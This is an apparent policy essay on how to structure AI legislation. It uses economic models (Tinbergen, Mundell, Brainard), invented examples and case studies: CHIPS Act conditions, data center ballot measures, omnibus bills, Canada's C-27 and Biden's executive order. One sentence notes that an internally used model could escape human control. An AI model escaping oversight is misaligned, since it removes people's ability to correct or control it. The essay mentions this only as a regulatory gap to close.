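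A long law can also miss a target if none of its instruments affects that target. The draft Great American AI Act contains many instruments for education and workforce policy. Adding ten more scholarship programs would not help it meet a target for reducing discrimination by AI systems, because that target's row in the table would still be almost all zeros. Lawmakers therefore need to check the instruments for each target as well as the total number.

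Enforcement affects how far each unit of an instrument moves the targets. Suppose the agency in charge of the evaluation duty loses half its inspectors, and each unit of the duty now moves safety by 2 and fairness by 0.5. The state still has two independent instruments and can hit both targets by doubling the evaluation duty from 2 to 4. But if the statute fixes the settings at 2 and 1, safety reaches 5 instead of 9, and fairness reaches 4 instead of 5. A bundled law can satisfy Tinbergen's rule even when its catastrophic-risk provision is badly weakened, and counting instruments can't show whether bundling causes such a loss.

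### The conditions on American chip subsidies

A dispute over American computer chip subsidies shows how easily people confuse having too many aims with having too few instruments. The CHIPS and Science Act, signed in August 2022, provided $39 billion for building advanced chip factories (Fortune, 2023). When the Commerce Department invited the first applications in February 2023, it required companies seeking more than $150 million to plan for their workers' child care (Crowell & Moring, *CHIPS in for the Children*, 2023). Other conditions covered wage levels and American-made construction materials (Bipartisan Policy Center, *Yes/No*).

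That April, the columnist Ezra Klein objected in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (2023), which named the habit of adding aims to a project after the bagel that comes with every topping. In a passage that Reason quotes, Klein argued that no single requirement need be decisive, but that together they regularly doom housing and highway projects and seemed to threaten the chip program. Bourne (2023), in *National Conservatives Can’t Wish Away Political Realities*, summarized the mechanism as higher costs that undermine the main goal of producing more. The phrase spread quickly but met resistance. According to Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once*, the BlueGreen Alliance defended an industrial policy that jointly served climate action, union jobs, American-made goods, and racial and economic equity.

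In Tinbergen's terms, a grant with a child care condition is two instruments, because the Commerce Department could change the size of the grant and the strictness of the condition separately, and the two have different effects. The complaint makes more sense as one about side effects and a fixed budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of grant money adds 4 to chip capacity, while each unit of the condition adds 2 to child care but takes 1 from capacity by raising costs. To add 10 to capacity and 4 to child care, the government needs 3 units of grants and 2 of the condition. Without the condition, it would need only 2.5 units of grants for the same capacity. If Congress funds only 2.5 units, adding the condition cuts the gain in capacity from 10 to 8.

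The chip program did have a tight budget. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that published the program's goals, acknowledged that the program's funds were a small fraction of the investment needed and that trade-offs would be necessary. Klein's point about accumulation also fits, because ten conditions that each reduce capacity a little can together reduce it a lot.

Defenders of the condition disputed the direction of its side effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told The 19th (2024) that child care was "an economic issue", because the program had to fill hundreds of thousands of jobs and needed more women in the workforce. If she was right, the condition adds to capacity. If the loss in the invented example became a gain of 1 per unit, the government could reach both targets with only 2 units of grants. Child care might then be another means of getting factories built and staffed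 rather than a separate target.

The political history suggests that child care was at least partly a separate target. The Biden administration had tried to guarantee families child care through a much larger bill, Build Back Better, which failed in the Senate. Without that bill, supporters pursued the same goal through a condition attached to chip subsidies. The Century Foundation's *CHIPS Act Child Care Requirements Already Showing Promise* presents measures like this as intermediate steps while supporters keep working for a broader law.

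The results so far give the critics little support, but they don't settle the argument. The 19th reported that by May 2024 the government had announced seven grant winners, five of them above the child care threshold, and that one of the five, Micron, had already started building a child care center. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Industrial Policy Gets Done* (2024) reported major American investments by all five top global chip companies and called workforce programs core to the policy's aims. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) called the fuss over the conditions "a nothingburger" and argued that too few conditions can also doom a project.

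These investments show that the conditions did not drive the big companies away, but not whether the factories would have been cheaper or faster to build without the conditions. Comparing projects just above and just below the $150 million threshold might help answer that, but only two of the first seven winners were below it, so there was little to compare. The conditions also took up staff time in a new office. Mike Schmidt, its first employee, recalled in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS Everything Bagel Work* that in September 2022 the office had no people, processes or strategy.

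A clearer target would have made the dispute easier to judge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) urged the government to replace the aim of "reshoring" chip production with a measurable one, such as the share of military electronics whose production would survive a supply shock in East Asia. Officials could then have estimated how much each condition raised or lowered that share.

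## Assigning each instrument to a target

A government with enough independent instruments still has to decide which one to adjust when it misses a target. An official who knew every number in the table of effects could solve the equations and set all the instruments at once, so the pairing of instruments with targets wouldn't matter. Usually, though, different agencies control different instruments and nobody knows the numbers exactly. The economist Robert Mundell showed in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962) that a bad pairing can then leave a country worse off than before it acted.

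### Interest rates and the budget

Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and no trade controls. It has two targets: full employment without inflation, and a balance of payments in which the money entering the country from trade and investment matches the money leaving it. It also has two instruments, the government's budget surplus and the interest rate.

A larger budget surplus and a higher interest rate both reduce spending, which lowers employment and imports. A higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so for the same effect on employment, it improves the balance of payments more than a larger surplus does.

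Suppose the country has full employment and a payments deficit, and the government uses the budget to close the deficit. It raises taxes, people buy fewer imports and the deficit disappears, but unemployment rises. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to restore employment. Spending and imports return to their original levels, but the lower rate drives capital abroad, so the deficit is now larger than at the start. If both keep responding this way, each round moves the budget and the interest rate further from the right settings.

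With the opposite pairing, the central bank raises the interest rate to close the deficit, and the government cuts taxes to restore employment. Spending and imports again return to their original levels, but the higher interest rate still attracts capital, so the remaining deficit is smaller than the original. The next round reduces it further.

Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the target on which it has the most influence, a rule now known as the assignment principle. In Mundell's words, it is a "necessary companion" to Tinbergen's rule, because that rule concerns whether a solution exists, not whether a given way of adjusting policies will lead to it.

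A country with a floating exchange rate may need a different pairing. The pairing also matters less when a country has both inflation and a payments deficit, because both targets then call for a larger budget surplus and a higher interest rate, so even badly paired policies start out in the right direction.

### Two agencies that adjust in turn

The invented example of the two duties shows how much the pairing can matter. One unit of the developer evaluation duty improves safety by 4 and fairness by 1, while one unit of the deployer audit duty improves safety by 1 and fairness by 3. The targets are 9 for safety and 5 for fairness, and 2 units of evaluation plus 1 unit of audits meet both.

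Suppose a safety agency controls evaluations and considers only safety, while a civil rights agency controls audits and considers only fairness. They take turns without communicating. With no audits at first, the safety agency sets evaluations at 2.25 to bring safety to 9. Fairness is then also 2.25, so the civil rights agency sets audits at about 0.92 to reach its fairness target. The audits add a little safety, so the safety agency lowers evaluations to 2.02, and the civil rights agency raises audits to 0.99. The audit setting starts 1 below the level that meets both targets, and the gap shrinks to 1/12 after one round and 1/144 after two.

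Now suppose the legislature swaps the instruments, so that the safety agency controls audits and the civil rights agency controls evaluations. Evaluations start at 2.1, close to the correct setting of 2. The safety agency sets audits at 0.6 to bring safety to 9. That leaves fairness at 3.9, so the civil rights agency raises evaluations to 3.2. The error in the evaluation setting has grown from 0.1 to 1.2.

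The factor of twelve comes from the table of effects. Under the right assignment, one extra unit of audits adds 1 to safety, and the safety agency offsets this by cutting evaluations by a quarter of a unit. That cut lowers fairness by a quarter of a point, which the civil rights agency restores with a twelfth of a unit of audits. Under the wrong assignment, one extra unit of evaluations adds 4 to safety, and the safety agency offsets this by cutting audits by 4 units. That cut lowers fairness by 12, and the civil rights agency needs 12 units of evaluations to restore it. The outcome doesn't depend on the agencies taking turns, as Mundell noted of the original case. If both adjust at the same time, the error still shrinks or grows by a factor of twelve, but over two rounds.

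Real agencies can't require a negative number of audits, so the errors would stop growing once one duty reached zero. Starting from 2.1, the agencies end up with no audits and 5 units of evaluations. Starting from 1.9, they end up with no evaluations and 9 units of audits, so the state relies entirely on bias audits to try to prevent catastrophes. If the targets are minimums, the state meets both either way, but it needs 5 or 9 units of duties instead of 3.

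The pairing depends on each instrument's relative effects on the two targets. Suppose each unit of evaluation did four times as much, adding 16 to safety and 4 to fairness. It would then add more to fairness than a unit of audits, which adds 3. But the civil rights agency should still control audits, because evaluations do four times as much for safety as for fairness, while audits do three times as much for fairness as for safety. Errors would still shrink to one twelfth of their size each round.

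Regulators that don't coordinate can therefore reach all their targets if each controls the instrument best suited to its own target. They don't need to know the table of effects or each other's plans. With the wrong instruments, regulators do more damage the more diligently they pursue their targets, because every full correction by one agency creates a larger problem for the other.

Even with the right instruments, each agency has to measure how far it is from its target. A civil rights agency can review hiring decisions every year, but a safety agency has to rely on indirect measures such as incident reports. Both agencies also need the legal power to change their instruments' settings, which they lack if those settings are fixed by statute.

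### When an instrument's effect is uncertain

These calculations assume that the agencies face known, steady effects, but nobody knows how much safety an evaluation duty will produce. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how such uncertainty changes the best setting. For a single instrument and a single target, the result is:

best setting = (mean effect × target) / (mean effect² + variance)

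The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far the effect typically falls from its mean. In an example where the evaluation duty is the only instrument, the safety target is 9 and each unit of the duty adds 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The best setting is then (9 × 4)/(4² + 2²), or 1.8. If the effect were certain, the best setting would be 9/4, or 2.25.

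The lower setting is better because each additional unit of the duty adds uncertainty as well as safety. At 2.25, safety averages the target of 9, but with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 1.8, it averages only 7.2, but the standard deviation falls to 3.6. Brainard's formula minimizes the expected squared miss, which equals the squared average miss plus the variance. This sum is 20.25 at the higher setting and 16.2 at the lower one. Uncertainty about outside events, such as how fast hackers improve, doesn't change the best setting if it is unrelated to the duty's effect, because it adds the same variance at every setting.

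Uncertainty is also a reason to use several instruments for one target. Suppose the state has a second safety duty with the same mean effect and standard deviation as the first, and errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The best setting is now 1 unit of each. Safety averages 8, and the expected squared miss falls from 16.2 to 9, because one duty may do better than expected when the other does worse. Brainard's case for several instruments follows the same logic as holding many stocks. The gain disappears if the duties always fail together, as they might if both relied on the same flawed test.

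Brainard did not present his result as a general case for caution, though it is sometimes cited as one. Barlevy explains in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that uncertainty can favor either a weaker or a stronger response, depending on the asymmetries in the problem. The asymmetry between doing too little and doing too much is especially relevant to catastrophic risk. Brainard's formula counts a shortfall of 2 as no worse than an excess of 2, but too little protection against a pandemic could lead to millions of deaths, while too much would mainly cost money and cause delay.

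If the effect of the evaluation duty follows a bell curve, the "cautious" setting of 1.8 has only a 31% chance of bringing safety to at least 9. The setting of 2.25, which the state would choose under certainty, has a 50% chance. Raising the chance to 84% would require doubling that setting to 4.5. Whether the extra safety justifies the higher setting depends on how bad a shortfall would be. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, by Garga, Herbst and colleagues, gave similar advice to the committee that sets American interest rates. It said that the most likely outcome is usually a good guide to policy when risks are symmetric, but not when one kind of error is more likely or more harmful.

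Policymakers may have no basis for assigning probabilities to a disaster that has never happened. They can then use robust control, which picks the policy with the least bad worst case. Critics object that this tailors policy to a scenario that may be very unlikely, and Barlevy adds that the chosen policy often changes with the list of scenarios considered. A stronger duty isn't always safer, since a duty to publish more test results could make the worst case worse.

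### Which AI instruments suit which targets

Measured effects of AI laws are scarce, so the assignments below rest on where each harm arises and who can prevent it.

| Target | Instruments | Why they suit the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophes | Model evaluations and incident reports | The harm may be irreversible, and developers can still fix a model before they release it. Incidents are more frequent than disasters. | Testers may also discover bias or manipulation. Large tests use electricity. |
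| Reducing discrimination | Anti-discrimination law and bias audits | The harm occurs in decisions about particular people, and courts can compensate them. Audits can reveal patterns that no single applicant would notice. | Auditors may find security holes. Employers may return to human decision-makers, who have their own biases. |
| Limiting environmental damage | Electricity tariffs and siting rules | The damage depends largely on where data centers are and how much power they use, which utilities can meter. | Higher costs may slow the training of both safe and dangerous models. Construction may move elsewhere. |
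| Countering disinformation | Labeling and platform duties | Makers of AI tools can mark content at its source, and platforms control how far it spreads. | Automated removal may affect some groups more than others. Strict content rules may make models avoid sensitive topics. |

All four rows have real examples. SB 53 requires incident reports, Illinois prohibits discriminatory AI in hiring, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Many states, including Ohio, have special electricity tariffs for data centers. California requires generative AI developers to make content traceable to its source, and the EU requires labels on synthetic media.

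The choice between prevention and response explains much of the table. LawAI argues that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, while responding afterwards lets lawmakers learn from what went wrong. A court can award money to a rejected job applicant, for example, but it can't undo a pandemic. Some victims can't afford a lawyer and others lose too little to justify a lawsuit, which is one reason to combine anti-discrimination law with audits. Labels at the source are a useful addition to removing fake videos, because if one appears two days before an election, a platform may not remove it until most voters have seen it.

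In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to regulating AI harm by harm. The general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to criminals. People who worry about fraud, biological weapons or lost jobs each propose rules for their own problem, and few people in those debates defend the benefits those rules would sacrifice. Leicht thinks the EU AI Act shows the result, since some systems face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. The essay recommends regulating inputs instead, such as the companies that build models and the computing power they use, and accepts that this would allow some preventable scams and job losses.

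In Mundell's terms, Leicht's objection is that the side effects are large. Separate agencies can correct their own errors only while the main effects outweigh the side effects. In the example of the two duties, the main effects multiply to 12 and the side effects to 1, but AI laws may have a smaller margin. Regulating inputs would still leave a need for other instruments. A limit on computing power would affect weapons risk and electricity use together, but it would do little about a small hiring program that rejects older applicants.

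Leicht's argument is more convincing on catastrophic risk. Rules on products may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though that model could still escape human control. A duty to evaluate models before release leaves the same gap, so lawmakers may need to impose that duty on developers from an earlier stage.

### Energy reports, tariffs and building bans

Governments have tried documentation, electricity pricing and limits on construction to address the environmental harms of AI. The EU AI Act's duty to document a model's energy use is the weakest of the three. A developer that doubles its energy use can comply by recording the larger number. The duty might discourage waste if customers or investors cared about the figures, but it is mainly useful as a measurement, because an agency that adjusts a tariff or a limit needs to know whether consumption is falling. However,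 a town can't learn from a model's total how much power or water a nearby data center uses.

The US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on electricity pricing, by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026), the bill would require state regulators to consider a standard for customers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. Under that standard, utilities would charge these customers the full cost of any new power plants and lines they need. These customers would also have to provide financial guarantees to protect households if a company abandoned its project after the utility had started building.

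The bill's effect would be limited because states could consider the standard and then reject it. Current law does not let Congress force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates (Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). The bill stalled on September 30, when the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless" and demanded a mandatory rule (Roll Call, 2026, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*). States were already adopting tariffs for large customers, and the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" their spread (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

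Even a mandatory tariff would mainly address household bills, not emissions. It would determine who pays for a new gas plant, but the plant would still emit carbon dioxide. Higher prices could lead companies to use less electricity, but the effect would be small if electricity is a minor part of their costs. The tariff would do even less for water supplies. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centers on energy prices, and 57% about the effect on water. Household bills, water use and emissions are separate targets by the test of distinctness.

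Local voters have used more direct instruments. On November 3, 2026, ballots in 10 states included 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures voters decided in the year to November 13 went against data centers.

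The measures in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include bans, caps on electricity demand, zoning decisions and requirements for voter approval. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a December 8 vote on a 180-day halt to new data centers of at least 2,500 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a December 15 vote on banning data centers whose combined demand would reach 25 megawatts. Clarksville, Arkansas, put up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center project on its December 1 ballot. Rejecting the bonds would make the project harder to finance but would not ban it.

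A binding limit on construction achieves a local target more reliably than a tariff or a report does. If Mandan bans large data centers, no new one will strain its grid or water supply. But a developer may build the same data center in the next county, leaving national electricity use unchanged, and emissions could rise if the power there is dirtier. Many local bans together might reduce national electricity use by making sites scarce, though nobody designed them to do that.

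An efficiency requirement or a cap on total consumption would better fit a national energy target. Germany's efficiency rule is one model. A data center with 100 megawatts of computers and a power usage effectiveness of 1.5 draws 150 megawatts. Lowering the ratio to 1.2 would cut this to 120 megawatts, wherever the site is. The rule still allows a company to add computers, so a government that wanted to cap total use would need another instrument.

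Most instruments that affect environmental targets are therefore in energy and land-use law, and neither the House bill nor the local limits needed to be part of an AI statute. Some members of Congress nonetheless want to use one instrument for several targets. They have proposed a full moratorium on AI data centers until there are safeguards to ensure that AI is safe and that data centers neither raise electricity prices nor harm the environment, ABC News reported. A moratorium could slow the growth of computing power, but it wouldn't test any existing model for dangerous abilities. It would also tie unrelated targets together, because progress on electricity prices alone wouldn't be enough to lift it.

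Keeping the subjects in separate bills doesn't guarantee that each gets attention. The House passed the electricity bill in a week when technology leaders were calling for slower AI development and members of both parties wanted guardrails. When reporters asked some House Republicans about their plans, they pointed to the electricity bill, which Gold noted does not address AI safety.

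## Choosing between one bill and several

After matching each target with an instrument, lawmakers still have to decide how many bills to write. Tinbergen's rule is no reason to prefer one bill or several, but legislators vote on bills, so how duties are grouped can determine whether a duty becomes law.

### How packaging changes a vote

Suppose three legislators are considering a safety duty for AI developers and a ban on biased hiring software. The invented numbers below show how much each legislator gains or loses if a proposal becomes law. Legislators vote for any bill that leaves them better off.

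| Proposal | Ames | Brook | Cole | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Hiring ban alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both in one bill | +2 | +2 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |

Ames cares a lot about disasters and slightly dislikes the hiring ban, while Brook has the opposite priorities. Each accepts a small loss for a larger gain, a trade that political scientists call logrolling. Neither provision has majority support on its own, but both become law.

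With different preferences, bundling has the opposite effect.

| Proposal | Ames | Brook | Cole | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty alone | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes 2–1 |
| Hiring ban alone | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Both in one bill | −2 | +2 | −2 | Fails 1–2 |

Ames now strongly opposes the hiring ban, and Cole strongly opposes the safety duty. Each provision would pass by two votes to one as a separate bill, but the combined bill fails because Ames and Cole both vote against it.

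Bundling helps a provision when its supporters care about it more than its opponents do, and hurts it when the opponents care more. If most legislators mildly favor a safety duty but a few fiercely oppose it, its sponsors have reason to keep it in its own bill.

A trade can succeed even if it leaves the group worse off overall. If every loss in the first table were 2 instead of 1, the combined bill would still pass because Ames and Brook would each gain 1, but Cole would lose 4, for a net loss of 2.

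Legislators can also attach an unpopular provision, or rider, to a bill they feel they must pass. If rejecting the annual budget would hurt each legislator ten times as much as accepting an unpopular clause, they will accept a budget that contains the clause. Legislators could use a rider to enact or repeal a safety duty.

All of this depends on whether legislators can take a bundle apart. In the first table, Cole could propose removing the hiring ban from the combined bill. Ames would be tempted to agree, because the ban is worth −1 to Ames. But Brook would then have no reason to support the safety duty, which would fail. The trade survives only if Ames foresees this or the rules forbid such amendments. Whoever controls the agenda therefore has considerable power. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia analyze that power in *Slicing and Bundling*, using a formal model in which an agenda setter decides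 which proposals to combine and which to put in separate bills.

### How often bundled provisions become law

Most of the evidence on omnibus laws comes from the US Congress. Krutz made the first systematic count in *Hitching a Ride* (2001). He sorted legislation into 19 broad topics and 224 narrower ones, and called a major bill "omnibus" if it both covered at least three broad topics or ten narrow ones and was more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. Of 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, 242 qualified, and over 98% of those became law.

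Krutz found that Congress seriously considered 3,190 bills between 1979 and 1994, and that leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to omnibus bills. About 98% of the attached bills became law, compared with 28% of the rest.

The gap between 28% and 98% may overstate how much attaching a safety bill would improve its chances, because leaders choose what to attach and might leave out a bill that would endanger the package. But Krutz found that leaders were more likely to attach bills that faced opposition in Congress or from the president, so many of the attached bills would probably have done worse than average alone.

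Congressional leaders have gotten measures past committees and a veto threat by attaching them to other bills. In 1982 an airport program needed the cooperation of nine committees and had failed repeatedly, so Senate leaders attached it to a tax bill. A few years later, President Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and promised to veto a bill renewing it. Congressional leaders put the renewal into an omnibus bill that contained things Reagan wanted, and he signed it.

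Health policy accounted for 66 of the 511 attachments, the largest share. About 22 committees handled part of health policy, and Krutz argues that leaders used omnibus bills to get around disputes among them. Committees could have similar disputes over AI, because those on commerce, labor, education, energy and the courts all have a claim to part of it.

Several of the health provisions were regulatory duties. COBRA, a 1986 budget law, required employers to let departing workers stay on the company's health plan for up to 18 months. A 1987 budget law overhauled nursing home regulation. COBRA's coverage rule is still in force, so a duty created in an omnibus law can last for decades.

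Krutz also found that some reforms are too large for leaders to attach. They did not try to put a reform the size of President Bill Clinton's health plan into a budget bill, because members wanted their normal role in such a large decision. By the same logic, an omnibus bill is more likely to include a short requirement to report AI incidents than a complete system for licensing models.

Passing bills inside other laws has since become more common. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked senators' bills that got past the committee stage. The share that became law inside other laws rose from 7% (36 bills) in the 2017–2018 Congress to 18% (102 bills) in the 2021–2022 Congress, while the share that died in the Senate fell from 49% to 37%. Among bills that the House sent to the Senate, the share enacted inside other laws rose from 7% to 12% over the same period,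 while the share enacted on their own stayed at 28%. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues report in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

These counts rely on software that searches new laws for the text of older bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) used this method to find "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a summary by the same researchers published by LegBranch, reports that hitchhikers made up about half of all bills that became law over two decades. Their sponsors were much more likely to belong to the minority party than the sponsors of other bills that became law.

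The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, shows how this can work even when the parties are far apart. The bill that became the act began as a seven-page proposal on mortgage help for military personnel. When it passed, it included many provisions that Republicans had first proposed, such as rules on nursing home transparency, although no Republican voted for it.

The same software could help test whether bundling weakens a safety duty. Researchers could compare the duty's text in its original bill with the text that became law, and do the same for similar duties that passed alone. The studies so far have looked at whole bills that survived largely intact within a single Congress, so they leave out bills that lost most of their content, which matter most for this question.

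Krutz also found that, across 23 Congresses, those that used omnibus bills more passed more important laws and a larger share of the important proposals before them. The result held after Krutz adjusted for the budget deficit, the start of a president's term and whether one party controlled both branches. But the sample is small, and many of the important laws were themselves omnibus bills, so part of the relationship comes from how important laws were counted.

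These studies measured how many bills passed, how long they were, how many subjects they covered and who sponsored them. They give good reason to think that bundling helps many provisions become law. They did not compare inspections, penalties or staffing under broad and narrow laws, so they can't show how well the provisions are enforced. Most of this work is American, though a 2021 volume edited by Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, which includes Krutz's *Omnibus Legislating in the U.S. Congress*, takes a comparative approach.

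### What happens after an omnibus law passes

*Unorthodox Lawmaking, Unorthodox Rulemaking* (Gluck, O'Connell and Po, 2015) comes closest to addressing enforcement. It describes "omnibus implementation", in which several agencies share responsibility for one long statute. Its evidence is mainly examples, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The Affordable Care Act, for example, encouraged hospitals and doctors to form groups that coordinate patients' care. The health department, the tax agency and two antitrust enforcers issued conflicting guidance on these groups, and the health department later wrote a role for the antitrust enforcers into its own regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave two financial regulators independent power over the same area because two congressional committees each wanted the agency it oversaw to be in control.

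Combining AI measures in one statute can divide enforcement. If five committees each write a chapter of an AI law, they may name five enforcers. Some division is useful when the chapters have distinct targets, as in Mundell's assignment principle. Division causes trouble when two agencies give the same company different instructions about the same duty.

Combining measures in one bill can also make the drafting worse. Gluck and colleagues note that omnibus bills are often long and messy, with errors and inconsistent wording, and that leaders may combine chapters written years apart. A company accused of breaking a safety duty could exploit an inconsistency in court. A narrow bill can contain mistakes too, but its drafters have fewer definitions to reconcile.

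Later omnibus laws can also weaken existing duties. A spending law of December 2014 undid a controversial part of Dodd-Frank without hearings. Congress can instead leave a duty on the books but forbid an agency to spend money on it. The same spending law barred the Interior Department from using its funds to issue further rules protecting the sage grouse as an endangered species. A safety duty passed in its own statute would be just as exposed to such provisions in later omnibus laws.

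However, riders can be hard to remove. Since 1996 Congress has repeatedly included a restriction on embryo research in its spending bills, and opponents have been unable to take it out without endangering the larger deal. A safety duty attached to a bill that Congress renews every year might be hard to remove for the same reason.

Agencies can also choose how many issues to settle in a single rule, as Nou and Stiglitz point out in *Regulatory Bundling*. An agency can therefore implement a narrow statute as part of a broad regulation, or a broad statute through a series of narrow ones.

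### Rules against combining subjects

Congress has no general rule against bills that cover several subjects, but most American state constitutions require each bill to deal with a single subject, and many apply the same rule to ballot initiatives. Michael Gilbert argued in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) that courts should use these rules against riders but not against logrolling. In the first table, Ames and Brook form a real majority for the package, but a rider can become law even though most legislators oppose it and have received nothing in return.

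The difficulty is deciding what counts as one subject. A judge could treat "artificial intelligence" as a single subject that covers weapons tests, hiring software and data centers, or treat each as a separate subject. Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka's *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010) examined court decisions on ballot initiatives and found that judges were more likely to uphold an initiative if their party affiliation suggested that they would like its policy, especially in states where courts enforced the rule aggressively.

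A strict rule could protect a popular safety duty from an unpopular rider, but it would also give opponents another ground to sue. Testing whether the targets are distinct might help judges, but the test would sometimes be too strict, because distinct targets may need the same definitions or inspectors.

### Canada's AI bill

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The act was the last part of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with consumer privacy. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill, including C-27.

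In April 2023 members of the House of Commons voted on the AI part separately from the privacy parts and approved both, so the AI part did not fail for lack of a majority. The whole bill then went to one committee, which started with the privacy clauses and had not reached the AI part when the session ended. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait behind those clauses.

A separate AI bill might still have failed. The AI part was controversial in its own right, and the minister responsible had to propose extensive amendments to it in late 2023. The same committee would probably have handled it. In the autumn of 2024 a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House, and prorogation would have killed a narrow bill too.

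The next government's plans also suggest that privacy was not the AI part's main problem. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not simply bring back the AI act, but he kept privacy reform on the agenda. Bundling probably delayed the AI part, but there is little sign that it would have become law on its own.

### Britain's postponed frontier bill

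Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After it won, ministers planned a short bill to require these companies to let the AI Safety Institute test their models. They had not introduced it by June 2025, when The Guardian reported that Technology Secretary Peter Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety. The broader plan delayed legislation until the next parliamentary session at the earliest.

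Putting copyright and a safety duty in the same bill was risky. Musicians, writers and film-makers were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission, and their supporters in the House of Lords had repeatedly held up another bill over the issue. Adding copyright could bring the safety duty new allies, but it could also tie the duty to a bitter dispute.

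The narrow bill had stalled before ministers broadened it. Earlier in 2025, The Guardian reported that they were holding it back partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. Breadth therefore can't explain the original delay, and a government reluctant to pass a narrow bill may have found a broader one a convenient reason to wait.

The same Labour manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament did so in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, a broad law that mostly concerns the use of data, while the frontier duty still had no bill of its own. But the ban also had few open opponents, whereas the frontier duty faced opposition from large companies and a possible quarrel with the United States.

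### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered safety, discrimination, workers, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. One provision, aimed at catastrophic risk, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the training of very large models, how they protected the models' weights and the results of safety tests. For most models, this reporting duty applied above the same computing threshold that SB 53 later used.

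President Donald Trump revoked the entire order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it, so the reporting duty ended before it became routine.

There is some evidence that objections to other parts of the order contributed. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on the technology. That phrase fits the sections on equity and civil rights better than a duty to report safety tests. If these sections made the order a target, the safety provision suffered because it was in the same order.

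Two narrower orders that Biden signed in his last week in office lasted longer. Trump amended the one on cybersecurity in June 2025 but kept much of its content. The one on building AI data centers lasted until July. But both dealt with subjects the new administration cared about, so their survival may have had little to do with their narrower scope.

The reporting duty itself also had critics. Some Republicans argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Trump's first-day order revoked 78 presidential actions, many of them narrow. A separate reporting order might have escaped notice for a while, but any president could have ended it with a signature. A statute would have protected the duty much better.

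### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This provision could have weakened safety regulation by blocking state laws on catastrophic risk, along with those on discrimination and deepfakes. Being part of a larger bill helped the provision pass the House, but did not stop the Senate from removing it soon afterward.

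The House approved the budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Her vote alone could have changed the result. Krutz had described the same problem decades earlier. Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity," when asked in 1998 whether he knew what was in an omnibus spending bill.

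In the Senate, Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. As Krutz explains, provisions that don't belong in such a bill need three-fifths of the Senate's votes to stay in. The sponsors therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. To win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and children, they also offered to shorten it to five years and add exceptions. Blackburn accepted the compromise, then withdrew her support.

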